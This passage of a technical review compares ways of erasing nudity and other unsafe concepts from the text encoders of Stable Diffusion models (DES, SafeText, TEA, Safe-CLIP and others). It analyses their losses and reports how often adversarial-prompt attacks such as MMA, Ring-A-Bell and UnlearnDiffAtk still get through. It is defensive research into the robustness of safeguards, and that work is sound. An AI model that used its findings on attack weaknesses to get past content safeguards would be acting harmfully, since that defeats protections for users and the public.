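Let u be the original encoder's embedding of an unsafe prompt, and n its embedding of the word "nudity". DES compares u with the embeddings of all the safe prompts and picks the one with the lowest cosine similarity, s*. It ignores CoPro's own pairing. The target is then

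$$t = s^* - \alpha\,\frac{n}{\|n\|}, \qquad \alpha = 200.$$

The subtraction is there because even the most distant safe embeddings turned out to be positively correlated with "nudity".

For a two-dimensional example, let "nudity" point along the first axis and set α to 4:

| Embedding | Coordinates | Similarity to "nudity" | Similarity to the unsafe prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompt | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 1.00 |
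| First safe prompt | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Second safe prompt | (1, 5) | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Target | (−3, 5) | −0.51 | 0.10 |

DES picks the second safe prompt because it is less similar to the unsafe one. Subtracting (4, 0) gives the target, which points away from "nudity".

The formulas don't show whether these vectors are the pooled output or the full token-level output, but the size of α suggests the full output. CLIP's final normalisation makes a typical number about 1 in size, so all 59,136 numbers together have a length of roughly √59,136 ≈ 243. A change of 200 is large relative to that length, but it would be far larger than the pooled vector, which has only 768 numbers. If this is right, DES trains the vectors that the denoiser uses, which Safe-CLIP may not do.

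The resulting pairs are odd. DES matched a sentence about a student blushing at an attractive teacher with one about zebras at sunset, and a saloon scene from an old western with jaguar cubs playing near their mother. Some of the "unsafe" sentences don't request sexual images. One mentions a historical document about women punished for prostitution, and DES paired it with granola bars in a hiker's backpack.

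### Three losses

A tilde marks an embedding from the encoder under training. Everything else comes from the original encoder and stays fixed, including e_∅, the embedding of the empty prompt. For a batch of B pairs, the losses are

$$L_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_i \big[1-\cos(\tilde u_i, t_i)\big],$$

$$L_{\text{safe}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_i \Big[\big(1-\cos(\tilde s_i, s_i)\big) + \big(1-\cos(\tilde s_i + \alpha\tfrac{n}{\|n\|},\, s_i)\big)\Big],$$

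$$L_{\text{neutral}} = 1-\cos(\tilde n, e_\varnothing),$$

and the total is λL_safe + (1 − λ)(L_unsafe + L_neutral), with λ = 0.3.

The unsafe loss moves each unsafe prompt to its target. Used alone, it severely degraded image quality, giving an FID of 106.34. Adding the safe loss brought FID down to 15.77, slightly better than the 16.57 of unmodified Stable Diffusion v1.5.

The first half of the safe loss is an ordinary preservation loss. The second half adds the nudity direction to the current embedding before comparing it with the original. In the two-dimensional example, a clearly safe embedding at (0, 5) becomes (4, 5), whose similarity to the original is 0.78, giving a loss of 0.22. An ambiguous embedding at (4, 3) becomes (8, 3), with a similarity of 0.96 and a loss of 0.04. Ahn and Jung intend the larger loss to keep clearly safe prompts close to their original embeddings, while ambiguous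 ones can move with the unsafe prompts.

The geometry supports this for shifts unrelated to nudity. Adding the nudity direction to an embedding that already points that way lengthens the vector, and the same shift rotates a longer vector less.

But with the adjustment, the loss also pushes safe prompts slightly away from "nudity". For example, if the clearly safe embedding moves from (0, 5) to (−1, 4.9), its total safe loss falls from 0.22 to 0.17. In practice the adjustment still helped a little. Without it, FID rose from 15.44 to 15.65 and the CLIP score fell from 25.52 to 25.43.

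### Why "nudity" becomes the empty prompt

The neutralisation loss gives the word "nudity" the embedding of an empty prompt. Classifier-free guidance then has no difference between the two to exaggerate, and the model draws as if the user had typed nothing. (The loss uses the original encoder's empty prompt. Nothing in it requires the retrained encoder to keep that embedding unchanged.)

Ahn and Jung use this loss mainly to counter attacks like Ring-A-Bell that rely on a nudity vector. An attacker who extracts that vector from a DES encoder should get something meaningless.

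This protection is limited because the attacker can use the original CLIP, which is public. Ring-A-Bell also computes its vector from the differences between pairs of prompts, not from a single word. Adding the neutralisation loss had a small measured benefit, lowering the average attack success rate (ASR) from 1.01% to 0.52%.

### Distance or subtraction?

Ahn and Jung tested their assumption about distance by training with different targets. The ASR below is an average over four sets of adversarial prompts for nudity, on which the unmodified model scores 78.04%.

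| Target | ASR | FID | CLIP score (×100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar safe prompt | 54.13% | 17.02 | 26.32 |
| Random safe prompt | 44.39% | 16.61 | 25.82 |
| Least similar safe prompt | 38.50% | 17.25 | 25.75 |
| Least similar, α = 50 | 20.74% | 16.16 | 25.97 |
| Least similar, α = 100 | 9.10% | 15.72 | 26.00 |
| Least similar, α = 200 | 0.52% | 15.44 | 25.52 |
| Least similar, α = 300 | 0.30% | 16.82 | 24.87 |

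Choosing the least similar safe prompt instead of a random one lowered ASR by about 6 points, and subtracting the nudity direction lowered it by another 38 points.

(α also sets the strength of the adjustment in the safe loss, so the last four rows change two things at once. But removing the adjustment altogether raised ASR only to 1.76%, so the subtraction must account for most of the improvement.)

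The DES paper omits an obvious experiment, subtracting the nudity direction from the *most* similar safe prompt. If that worked nearly as well, DES would not need distant targets, and its pictures could stay much closer to what the user asked for.

### Do ordinary sentences protect against adversarial prompts?

DES trains on readable sentences, while many attacks use garbled strings of word fragments. The training still works, according to Ahn and Jung, because adversarial prompts occupy the same part of the embedding space as ordinary unsafe prompts, so moving one group moves the other.

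To test this, they measured the cosine similarity between the "nudity" vector and the embeddings of adversarial prompts. It was positive before training and negative afterwards. In a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, most adversarial prompts also moved towards the safe ones, which stayed roughly where they were.

DES did not move the embeddings of some prompts from I2P and from SneakyPrompt, an attack that disguises unsafe prompts as safe ones. Ahn and Jung point out that I2P contains many harmless prompts and that SneakyPrompt's prompts often fail to produce nudity anyway.

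This is decent evidence that the change carries over to strings the encoder never saw in training, but weaker evidence for the explanation, because the distant safe prompts were also positively correlated with "nudity" before training. A positive correlation therefore doesn't show that a prompt belongs with the unsafe ones.

Garbled strings with no sexual meaning would be a useful control. If those also moved away from "nudity", the encoder might be treating any strange text as unsafe instead of detecting what the attack had hidden in it. It would also help to know whether the few attacks that still worked were the ones whose embeddings had stayed positive.

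The test also says little about white-box attacks on the retrained encoder. UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded against DES on 18.31% of its prompts.

### Violence, hate and self-harm

For a broader version of DES, Ahn and Jung added 8,931 prompt pairs from CoPro's violence and illegal-activity categories and replaced "nudity" in the neutralisation loss with "nudity, blood, politics". The table shows the share of I2P prompts for which Q16, the broader of the two common image classifiers, flagged unsafe content.

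| I2P category | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | AdvUnlearn | DES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 41.93% | 9.26% | 4.23% |
| Illegal activity | 19.39% | 3.30% | 1.10% |
| Hate | 20.35% | 1.30% | 0.87% |
| Self-harm | 35.83% | 4.37% | 0.50% |
| Harassment | 21.48% | 4.73% | 1.33% |
| Shocking content | 41.36% | 7.83% | 3.27% |
| Average | 30.06% | 5.13% | 1.88% |

The result seems solid, since Yousaf and colleagues later reported an average of 2.2% for DES on the same categories. It also extends to self-harm, which had the lowest rate of all even though none of the added pairs came from a self-harm category. Prompts about self-harm may share enough vocabulary with violent ones for the training to cover both.

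The comparison with AdvUnlearn is less fair than it looks. AdvUnlearn's FID and CLIP score in this test are identical to those of its nudity-erased encoder, so Ahn and Jung probably used that encoder, which was not trained to erase violence. It still removed most of the violence, which is a little worrying because it suggests that the training affected much more than its target.

Covering more categories made ordinary images worse. FID rose from 15.44 for the nudity-only version to 19.10, and the CLIP score fell from 25.52 to 24.90. Subtraction again accounted for most of the reduction in unsafe content, since the average rate was still 21.66% with α set to 0.

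### Foxes and shirtless men

A distant target can produce a picture unrelated to the request. In one of Ahn and Jung's examples, an adversarial prompt for sexual content produced a painting of a fox. An attack test counts this as a complete success for the defense, which is probably right for a deliberate attack. But it would be a strange result for someone who asked for a figure study and would have been happy with a clothed model. Safe-CLIP and HiRM-S, by contrast, aim to keep the rest of the request.

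The replacement is sometimes closer to the original prompt. When an I2P prompt named the actor Tom Holland, DES kept the subject and removed the unsafe content, while AdvUnlearn drew something unrelated. There is no measurement of how often DES preserves the harmless part of an unsafe prompt.

Because DES lets the embeddings of ambiguous prompts move, harmless prompts about bare skin can also give worse results. The CLIP score for "A shirtless man in a hat making lunch" fell from 30.34 to 22.06, and the score for another prompt about a man with no shirt on fell by about as much.

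The problem does not show up in averages. Among COCO captions, the quarter most similar to "nudity" lost 0.84 points of CLIP score and the least similar quarter lost 0.99, but presumably few captions even in the most similar quarter involve bare skin.

Ahn and Jung suggest lowering α or λ for users who want to allow milder content. Their results support lowering α, but lowering λ would have the opposite effect because λ is the weight on the safe loss. Reducing λ from 0.3 to 0.2 cut ASR to 0.18% and the CLIP score to 24.21, while raising it to 0.4 gave an ASR of 1.98% and a CLIP score of 26.11.

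### SafeText: moving unsafe prompts without a target

Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, also retrained only the encoder, but without choosing any destination for unsafe prompts. For safe prompts p and unsafe prompts p*, their method minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\,\|\tau_\theta(p)-\tau(p)\| \;+\; 0.2\;\mathbb{E}_{p^*}\,\big|\cos(\tau_\theta(p^*),\tau(p^*))\big|.$$

The first term keeps safe embeddings in place. The second pushes an unsafe prompt's new embedding away from its old one until the two are perpendicular, where the term is smallest. After training on 30,000 prompts of each kind, SafeText removed at least 98.7% of exposed body parts on hand-written unsafe prompts and at least 98.4% on adversarial ones, although none of the attacks used the retrained encoder's weights. SafeText also changed images from safe prompts much less than AdvUnlearn did, with an LPIPS distance from the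 originals of about 0.21, compared with 0.51 to 0.67.

Hu and colleagues changed embeddings by the same amount either by rotating them or by lengthening them. Rotation removed 99.3% of the nudity and lengthening only 35.7%, which supports DES's use of cosine similarity for unsafe prompts. But for safe prompts, both kinds of change altered the image substantially, and SafeText preserved images much better when it used ordinary distance instead of cosine similarity. DES uses only cosine similarity for safe prompts, so it might preserve images from safe prompts better if its safe loss also constrained the length of embeddings.

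## TEA: making concept prompts indistinguishable from safe ones

TEA (Text Encoder Alignment), a 2026 method from Farashah and colleagues, trains a small classifier, called a discriminator, to separate the encoder's embeddings of concept prompts from its embeddings of safe "anchor" prompts. At the same time, it trains the encoder to make the discriminator fail. The anchor prompts as a group define what a safe embedding looks like, whereas DES gives every unsafe prompt a fixed target and SafeText pushes unsafe prompts away from their old embeddings without giving them a target. If no classifier could separate the two groups, the denoiser could not draw nudity more often from one than from the other.

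TEA adapts an idea from *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015). A classifier that has learned to judge book reviews often does worse on reviews of kitchen appliances, so Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues trained a network's internal vectors to be useful for judging a review but useless for telling which kind of product it was about. TEA replaces the two kinds of review with concept prompts and anchor prompts.

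### Fifty prompts and a small classifier

To erase nudity, Farashah and colleagues had GPT-5.3 Instant write 50 concept prompts and five anchors for each, which makes 250 pairs. The anchors keep roughly the same subject and setting. For example, "topless woman in garden" is paired with "woman in floral summer dress in garden" and "portrait of a woman picking flowers". They used 20 concept prompts to erase an artist and 10 to erase a celebrity, again with five anchors each.

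The discriminator D has two layers and about 296,000 parameters. It takes the vector at a single position and outputs the probability that this vector came from a concept prompt. Let C and A be the non-padding positions of a concept prompt and its anchor, and let h_t^c and h_t^a be the current encoder's vectors at those positions. The discriminator minimises

$$L_D = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t\in C} -\log D(h_t^c) \;+\; \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A} -\log\big(1-D(h_t^a)\big),$$

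and the encoder minimises 0.5 L_adv + L_pres, where

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t\in C} -\log\big(1-D(h_t^c)\big), \qquad L_{\text{pres}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}\big[1-\cos(h_t^a,\,\bar h_t^a)\big].$$

Here h̄_t^a is the original encoder's vector at the same position. If the discriminator gives the vector at "woman" a 90% chance of coming from a concept prompt, the adversarial loss there is −log 0.1 ≈ 2.30. At 50%, the loss falls to 0.69. The preservation loss keeps the anchors' vectors pointing in their original directions. It covers the start marker, whose vector is the same in every prompt, but the anchors do not include the empty prompt.

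No loss term compares a concept prompt with its own anchor. The vectors for the topless woman prompt only have to resemble vectors from anchor prompts in general, not those for the woman in the floral dress. This gives the encoder more freedom than Safe-CLIP or DES does, but it also means that no loss directly requires the image to keep the prompt's other details, such as the garden.

Training alternates between one discriminator update and one encoder update. Two passes over 250 pairs at a batch size of 32 make about 16 updates, which take about 5 seconds on an A100 GPU. Stable Diffusion 3.5 has three text encoders, and each gets its own discriminator.

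### Why the anchors pass through the current encoder

Farashah and colleagues also tried computing the anchors' vectors once with the original encoder and keeping them fixed, as DES does with its targets. The discriminator's accuracy stayed high throughout training, and the adversarial loss grew large. They conclude that the discriminator became too strong to give the encoder a useful gradient.

A likely reason is that fixed anchors make the discriminator's task too easy. Every update slightly changes the encoder's output for all prompts. If the concept vectors come from the new encoder and the anchor vectors from the old one, the discriminator can separate them by this general drift instead of by anything related to nudity. When both come from the current encoder, they share the drift, so the discriminator can't use it to tell them apart.

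The evidence for this choice is training curves, not attack results. Farashah and colleagues recorded the curves on the encoders of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with a larger set of CoPro prompts, because 250 pairs gave too few updates to show the effect. The choice may matter less in the 16 updates that TEA uses on v1.4.

### From separability to risk

Farashah and colleagues also derive a bound that connects the discriminator's task to the generated images. Let h(z) be the probability that the frozen denoiser generates the concept from embedding z. The *concept risk* of a group of prompts is the average of h over their embeddings. R_c and R_a are the concept risks of the concept prompts and the anchor prompts, both with the retrained encoder.

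The bound uses the H-divergence, a measure of how well any classifier η in some class H can separate two groups:

$$d = 2\,\sup_{\eta\in H}\big|\Pr_c[\eta=1]-\Pr_a[\eta=1]\big|.$$

It is 0 if every classifier in the class flags the same share of both groups, and 2 if one of them separates the groups perfectly. The derivation has four steps:

1. Pick a threshold t between 0 and 1, and consider the classifier that flags an embedding whenever h(z) > t. The bound assumes that H contains this classifier for every t.
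2. By the definition of d, the shares of concept and anchor embeddings that this classifier flags differ by at most d/2.
3. The average of any quantity between 0 and 1 equals the area under the curve that gives the share of cases above t. For example, if h is 0.2 for half the prompts and 0.8 for the other half, the share above t is 1 until t = 0.2 and then ½ until t = 0.8. The area is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, which is the average.
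4. The curves for the two groups never differ by more than d/2, and t runs over an interval of length 1, so the areas also differ by at most d/2.

Therefore

$$R_c \;\le\; R_a + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d.$$

If anchor prompts produce nudity 1% of the time and the divergence is 0.1, concept prompts can produce it at most 6% of the time. The adversarial loss is meant to lower d, and the preservation loss keeps R_a low by holding the anchors close to embeddings that were already safe.

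### What the bound leaves open

The bound limits only the average risk over a particular distribution of prompts. An average risk of 6% over 1,000 prompts could mean that each prompt occasionally produces nudity, or that 60 of them produce it every time, and an attacker needs only one that works. The inequality also holds for adversarial prompts, but with their own value of d, and TEA trains only on ordinary captions.

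Measuring d is also difficult. The class H must contain classifiers that match the denoiser's own behaviour, which depends on all 59,136 numbers in the embedding. TEA's discriminator takes only one position at a time as input. To check the trained encoder, Farashah and colleagues average each prompt's vectors and apply a linear classifier, which separates the two groups less well than before. Neither test is strong enough to show that d is small.

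To see why, suppose that each embedding has two positions with one number each, either 1 or −1. The two numbers are equal in anchor prompts and opposite in concept prompts. A classifier that sees one position at a time does no better than chance, and the best linear classifier on both numbers is right in three cases out of four. Its error rate ε is therefore 1/4, and the standard estimate of the divergence, 2(1 − 2ε), which Ganin and colleagues also use, is 1. But multiplying the two numbers separates the groups perfectly, so the true divergence is 2, and the bound then allows any risk.

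Similar failures occur in practice. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) used the same kind of training to remove information about race from a network that classified tweets. By the end, the discriminator's accuracy was 49.0%, where chance was 50%. A new classifier with the same architecture, trained on the finished vectors, reached 56.0%, and 63.1% on another task. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that nonlinear classifiers can also recover attributes that a linear test no longer detects. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of existing erasure methods for such vectors. Training a new nonlinear classifier on TEA's complete output would be a much better test than the linear one.

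Even then, if the new classifier succeeded, that wouldn't prove that erasure had failed. Many of the anchors mention dresses, robes or scarves, so a classifier might separate the groups by clothing words that have no effect on whether the denoiser draws nudity. Only the narrower class of classifiers based on h matters. Computing those requires generating images from the embeddings and checking them for nudity, which measures the risk directly. The bound therefore explains why TEA's design is sensible, but it can't replace tests on images.

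Farashah and colleagues also prove that the game between discriminator and encoder has an equilibrium at which the two groups have identical distributions and d is zero. The proof allows the discriminator to be any function and assumes that some encoder can make the distributions identical while preserving the anchors. But a real encoder gives different prompts at least slightly different vectors, so an unlimited classifier could memorise which vectors belong to which group. The theorem also does not show that 16 updates come close to the equilibrium.

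### Balancing the two losses

Farashah and colleagues trained six versions of TEA for nudity on Stable Diffusion v1.4 to see how much the loss weights matter. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on two sets of adversarial prompts, and the FID and CLIP score on 1,000 COCO captions. On Ring-A-Bell, the ASR was zero for every version. The main experiments use the weights in the third row.

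| Preservation weight | Adversarial weight | MMA | P4D | FID | CLIP score (×100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.90% | 1.84% | 48.13 | 30.34 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50% | 0.74% | 52.65 | 30.01 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.20% | 2.21% | 46.50 | 30.65 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.90% | 1.47% | 46.41 | 30.54 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 11.20% | 3.68% | 42.63 | 30.97 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.40% | 2.21% | 45.24 | 30.70 |

Increasing the preservation weight improved ordinary images at both adversarial weights. Erasure was strong in every row except the fifth, where the preservation weight was four times the adversarial weight. TEA therefore doesn't need carefully tuned weights, at least for nudity.

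The table also gives a rough idea of how much results vary between runs. AdamW, the optimiser, largely ignores the overall scale of a loss, so two settings with the same ratio of loss weights should produce nearly the same encoder. The third and sixth rows have the same ratio, yet MMA succeeded 1.20% of the time in one and 3.40% in the other, and their FIDs differ by 1.26. Differences smaller than these are probably not meaningful.

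### Anchors made by deletion

Since many anchors mention clothes, TEA might work by replacing nudity with a dress or a robe. Farashah and colleagues tested this with a new set of anchors made by only deleting the concept, so "naked woman standing at the beach" became "woman standing at the beach". They added light paraphrases to keep the number of anchors the same, but did not add any words for clothing.

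Erasure still worked. The ASR rose from 1.20% to 4.00% on MMA, from 0% to 0.93% on Ring-A-Bell and from 2.21% to 2.57% on P4D. The CLIP score stayed at 30.65, and FID improved slightly, from 46.50 to 45.36. (The rates fit test sets of 1,000, 107 and 272 prompts. If those are the sizes, the last two increases amount to one extra prompt each.)

Farashah and colleagues attribute the increase to ambiguous anchors. Deleting the concept can leave a caption such as "a woman taking a bath", which still suggests nudity and makes the safe group less clearly safe. This explanation is plausible, but the MMA result is only slightly above the 3.40% from the loss-weight experiment, so part of the increase could be ordinary variation.

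The result matters for erasing concepts that have no obvious substitute. One badly chosen anchor spoiled UCE's results, but TEA needs only a group of prompts without the concept, and their exact wording seems to matter much less. However, this test covered only nudity.

### Why aligning the word "nude" is not enough

A concept prompt and its anchor often share most of their words. For "a nude woman in a forest" and "a woman in a forest", the discriminator learns to label the vectors at "woman" and "forest" as concept vectors in the first prompt and anchor vectors in the second. These labels look contradictory, and aligning only the vector at "nude" might seem more precise.

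Farashah and colleagues tried that. They marked the words that express the concept in every training prompt by hand, then retrained TEA with the adversarial loss on those positions only:

| Positions aligned | MMA | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | FID | CLIP score (×100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 93.20% | 98.13% | 86.40% | – | 31.51 |
| The concept's own words | 28.30% | 0.00% | 6.99% | 42.89 | 30.88 |
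| All non-padding positions | 1.20% | 0.00% | 2.21% | 46.50 | 30.65 |

Aligning only the concept's own words let the MMA attack succeed 28.30% of the time, compared with 1.20% when aligning all positions. But it preserved ordinary images better, with a lower FID and a higher CLIP score.

Part of this difference comes from the strength of the training rather than the choice of positions. The version of TEA with weights of 2.0 and 0.5 aligned all positions and had an FID of 42.63, almost the same as the narrow version's. Its MMA rate was 11.20%, less than half the narrow version's, and its CLIP score was slightly higher. Because image quality was about equal, this comparison is better evidence for aligning all positions than the original one, although it shows a smaller advantage.

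According to Farashah and colleagues, this happens because attention copies information about "nude" to later positions, such as "forest" and the end marker, where the denoiser can still use it.

Direct tests on Stable Diffusion support this. In *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't*, Li, van de Weijer and colleagues (2024) used the prompt "a man without glasses", from which the model usually draws a man with glasses. The glasses remained when the researchers set the vector at "glasses" to zero, and also when they instead set the vectors at the end marker and all the padding to zero. The glasses disappeared only when both were removed, often with other unwanted changes to the image. So the information was in at least two places, and either was enough to produce the glasses.

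The token positions that hold this information seem to vary by concept. *Uni-AdaVD* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar masking test inside v1.4's cross-attention layers. Masking the words of the prompt removed Snoopy, while masking the end-marker positions worked better for nudity. In FLUX, which uses T5, neither mask reliably removed the concept. These results rest on example pictures, but they fit the ablation well. If much of the information about nudity is near the end of the sequence, training on the word "nude" alone would miss it.

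Evidence also suggests that the vectors for most words contain little information about neighbouring words. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) generated images from the vectors for one word or phrase at a time, replacing all the others with padding from an empty sequence. They checked whether anything else from the prompt appeared. In FLUX-schnell, this happened for only 10.65% of 15,950 pairs of words or phrases. The vector at "dog" in "a green dog", for instance, contained no visual information about green.

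A T5 vector therefore doesn't necessarily contain the whole prompt, even though every position can attend to every other. With CLIP's encoder in SDXL-Turbo, by contrast, images from the end marker alone matched the prompt 62% of the time, compared with 73% for the full prompt. The vectors at individual words often produced nothing recognisable.

In v1.4, then, leftover information about nudity is more likely to be in the end marker than in words like "forest". Farashah and colleagues compared only two options, aligning the concept's own words and aligning all non-padding positions. Aligning only the concept's words and the end marker might keep most of the robustness with less damage to ordinary images.

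TEA's losses also skip the padding, which makes up 69 of the 77 positions in a prompt like "a nude woman in a forest". The low attack success rates suggest that TEA's training changes the padding vectors anyway, probably because v1.4 pads with the end marker, whose vector the losses do cover. An encoder that pads with a different token might need a separate loss for the padding.

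## How much nudity, style and identity the erased encoders remove

Each research team tested its own method with its own prompts and detector settings, so the most useful comparisons come from studies that put several methods through the same test. Farashah and colleagues ran one on Stable Diffusion v1.4, using three fixed sets of adversarial prompts for nudity. Nobody had adapted these prompts to the erased models. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR):

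| Method | What it changes | MMA | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | nothing | 93.20% | 98.13% | 86.40% | 92.58% |
| Safe-CLIP | text encoder | 52.10% | 65.42% | 50.37% | 55.96% |
| UCE | denoiser | 75.50% | 21.50% | 33.09% | 43.36% |
| ESD | denoiser | 45.60% | 26.17% | 26.10% | 32.62% |
| SalUn | denoiser | 3.20% | 3.74% | 5.15% | 4.03% |
| GLoCE | denoiser | 3.80% | 0.00% | 5.51% | 3.10% |
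| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 2.10% | 0.93% | 1.10% | 1.38% |
| DES | text encoder | 1.50% | 0.93% | 1.10% | 1.18% |
| TEA | text encoder | 1.20% | 0.00% | 2.21% | 1.14% |

AdvUnlearn, DES and TEA removed almost all nudity on these prompts, while Safe-CLIP failed on more than half of them. TEA ranked first, but its lead is too small to mean much. If the test set sizes inferred from the rates are correct, attacks succeeded on 18 of 1,379 prompts against TEA, 19 against DES and 25 against AdvUnlearn. Two versions of TEA with the same ratio of loss weights differed by more than that lead, with a gap of 22 prompts on MMA alone.

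A second comparison on v1.4, by Yousaf and colleagues, reversed the order. Average ASR over five sets of prompts was 67.6% for the original model, 38.1% for Safe-CLIP, 1.0% for DES, 0.4% for AdvUnlearn and 1.2% for SAGE, their own extension of DES. They also tested SafeR-CLIP, which moves each unsafe prompt to a nearby safe embedding instead of a predefined partner. Its average ASR was 35.1%, only slightly better than Safe-CLIP's, and it did worse than Safe-CLIP on Ring-A-Bell.

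Ahn and Jung had earlier ranked DES ahead of AdvUnlearn, with rates of 0.52% and 1.44%. The TEA study is not a fully independent check on that result, since Farashah and colleagues probably reused the earlier measurements for AdvUnlearn, GLoCE, SalUn and SAFREE. The two papers give identical rates for these four methods on all three sets, to two decimal places, although one used v1.5 and the other v1.4. The safest reading is that AdvUnlearn, DES and TEA are tied.

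### Body parts on ordinary prompts

Ahn and Jung also generated images from I2P, the collection of real users' prompts, and counted the exposed body parts that NudeNet detected. Their totals include feet, bellies and armpits, which often appear in harmless pictures. The last column leaves those out:

| Method | What it changes | All detected parts | Without feet, bellies and armpits |
|---|---|---|---|
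| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | nothing | 851 | 369 |
| Safe-CLIP | text encoder | 404 | 154 |
| UCE | denoiser | 216 | 79 |
| GLoCE | denoiser | 105 | 41 |
| ESD | denoiser | 105 | 28 |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 27 | 4 |
| SalUn | denoiser | 21 | 2 |
| DES | text encoder | 16 | 1 |

More than half of the nudity detections in the original model's images were of feet, bellies and armpits. Excluding these, AdvUnlearn and DES left almost no detections, but Safe-CLIP left 154, including 89 of exposed female breasts. Safe-CLIP removed less than any denoiser method in the table.

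Farashah and colleagues ran a similar test on v1.4 with all 4,703 I2P prompts. TEA left eight detections, a reduction of more than 99% and the largest of any method they compared. Male body parts disappeared about as thoroughly as female ones, even though most of TEA's training prompts describe women. This is good evidence that TEA's erasure generalizes beyond its 50 concept prompts.

### Attacks that use the erased model

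White-box attacks use the erased model's own weights, so they should be a harder test than a fixed list. Ahn and Jung ran four of them on v1.5, including CCE, which learns an input vector instead of searching for text. The table covers the other three, two of which also exist as fixed lists:

| Method | MMA, fixed → white-box | Ring-A-Bell, fixed → white-box | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 73.93% → 73.93% | 98.13% → 98.13% | 95.78% |
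| Safe-CLIP | 21.21% → 17.27% | 65.42% → 51.58% | 77.46% |
| UCE | 33.30% → 33.30% | 21.50% → 21.50% | 67.61% |
| GLoCE | 3.80% → 3.80% | 0.00% → 0.00% | 64.08% |
| ESD | 8.50% → 8.50% | 26.17% → 26.17% | 60.56% |
| SalUn | 3.20% → 3.20% | 3.74% → 3.74% | 24.65% |
| AdvUnlearn | 2.10% → 2.73% | 0.93% → 0.00% | 19.72% |
| DES | 0.40% → 1.82% | 0.93% → 0.00% | 18.31% |

For the denoiser methods, the fixed and white-box versions of MMA and Ring-A-Bell give exactly the same rates, probably because both attacks search with the text encoder alone. Denoiser methods leave the encoder unchanged, so repeating the search finds no new prompts.

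For Safe-CLIP, the white-box versions were weaker than the fixed lists because an encoder that has partly lost the concept of nudity is poorly suited to finding prompts that express it. A real attacker could search with the original CLIP instead, so the higher of the two rates better reflects the risk.

UnlearnDiffAtk is the more revealing test because it also uses the denoiser. It succeeded on 110 of 142 prompts against Safe-CLIP, 28 against AdvUnlearn and 26 against DES. AdvUnlearn and DES again differ too little to matter, but both are much weaker here than on the fixed lists, where their attack success rates were around 1%. GLoCE's rate rises the most, from at most 5.51% on the fixed lists to 64.08% under UnlearnDiffAtk.

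Farashah and colleagues report that TEA had the lowest attack success rate of the methods they compared under all three attacks. These attacks all search for text, and attacks that do not use words can get around an erased encoder more easily.

### Is erasure in the encoder inherently more robust?

Ahn and Jung conclude from their results that erasing a concept in the text encoder is more robust than erasing it in the denoiser, as do Farashah and colleagues. The best evidence is an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which AdvUnlearn's training lowered the attack success rate far more when applied to the encoder than when applied to the denoiser.

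Safe-CLIP's results contradict the general claim in the tables that the two teams cite. It was less robust than ESD and UCE on the fixed prompts in the TEA study, and less robust than ESD, UCE, GLoCE and SalUn under UnlearnDiffAtk.

Diff-QuickFix is another counterexample. In tests by Lee and colleagues, it did worse than seven of the eight denoiser methods under both UnlearnDiffAtk and MMA, and better only than ESD.

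Some denoiser methods are also hard to attack. SalUn's ASR under UnlearnDiffAtk was 9.80% in Lee and colleagues' tests, about half the rate for HiRM-S. STEREO, which searches for adversarial prompts before it retrains the denoiser, averaged 2.5% in Yousaf and colleagues' comparison. (ASR leaves out image quality, so neither is necessarily the better choice.)

The robust encoder methods AdvUnlearn, TEA and HiRM also all train the vectors at individual token positions, which the denoiser uses, and DES, another robust method, probably does too. Safe-CLIP's losses seem to act on the pooled output instead, and Diff-QuickFix rewrites one matrix using a short list of names. The choice of vectors to train may therefore matter as much as the choice of network, but with so few methods, other differences could explain the pattern equally well. Retraining Safe-CLIP on the same sentences with token-level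 losses would test this directly.

### Why Safe-CLIP scores 21% in one paper and 52% in another

Published results for the same method on MMA prompts vary enormously:

| Study | Base model | Original model | Safe-CLIP | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and Jung | v1.5 | 73.93% | 21.21% | 8.50% | 33.30% |
| Yousaf and colleagues | v1.4 | 80.4% | 25.2% | – | – |
| Farashah and colleagues | v1.4 | 93.20% | 52.10% | 45.60% | 75.50% |
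| Lee and colleagues | v1.4 | 67.90% | – | 57.40% | 11.60% |

Safe-CLIP's results in the two tests differ even after adjusting for their different starting rates. It removed 71% of the successful attacks in Ahn and Jung's test but only 44% in Farashah and colleagues'.

The detector's threshold probably explains much of this gap, because Farashah and colleagues lowered NudeNet's threshold from 0.6 to 0.45 for the MMA test. For Safe-CLIP, ESD and UCE, their Ring-A-Bell and P4D rates match Ahn and Jung's exactly, but their MMA rates are much higher. AdvUnlearn's MMA rate is the same in both papers. If Farashah and colleagues reused that rate, it may have been measured at a higher threshold than TEA's, which would make AdvUnlearn look slightly better than it should.

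But the threshold can't fully explain the difference, because Lee and colleagues also used 0.45 on v1.4 and found nudity in 67.90% of the original model's images, not 93.20%. Another possible cause is the list of body parts that count as nudity. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) counts feet, bellies and armpits, while Lee and colleagues left all three out of both their six-part list for MMA and their four-part list for the full I2P set.

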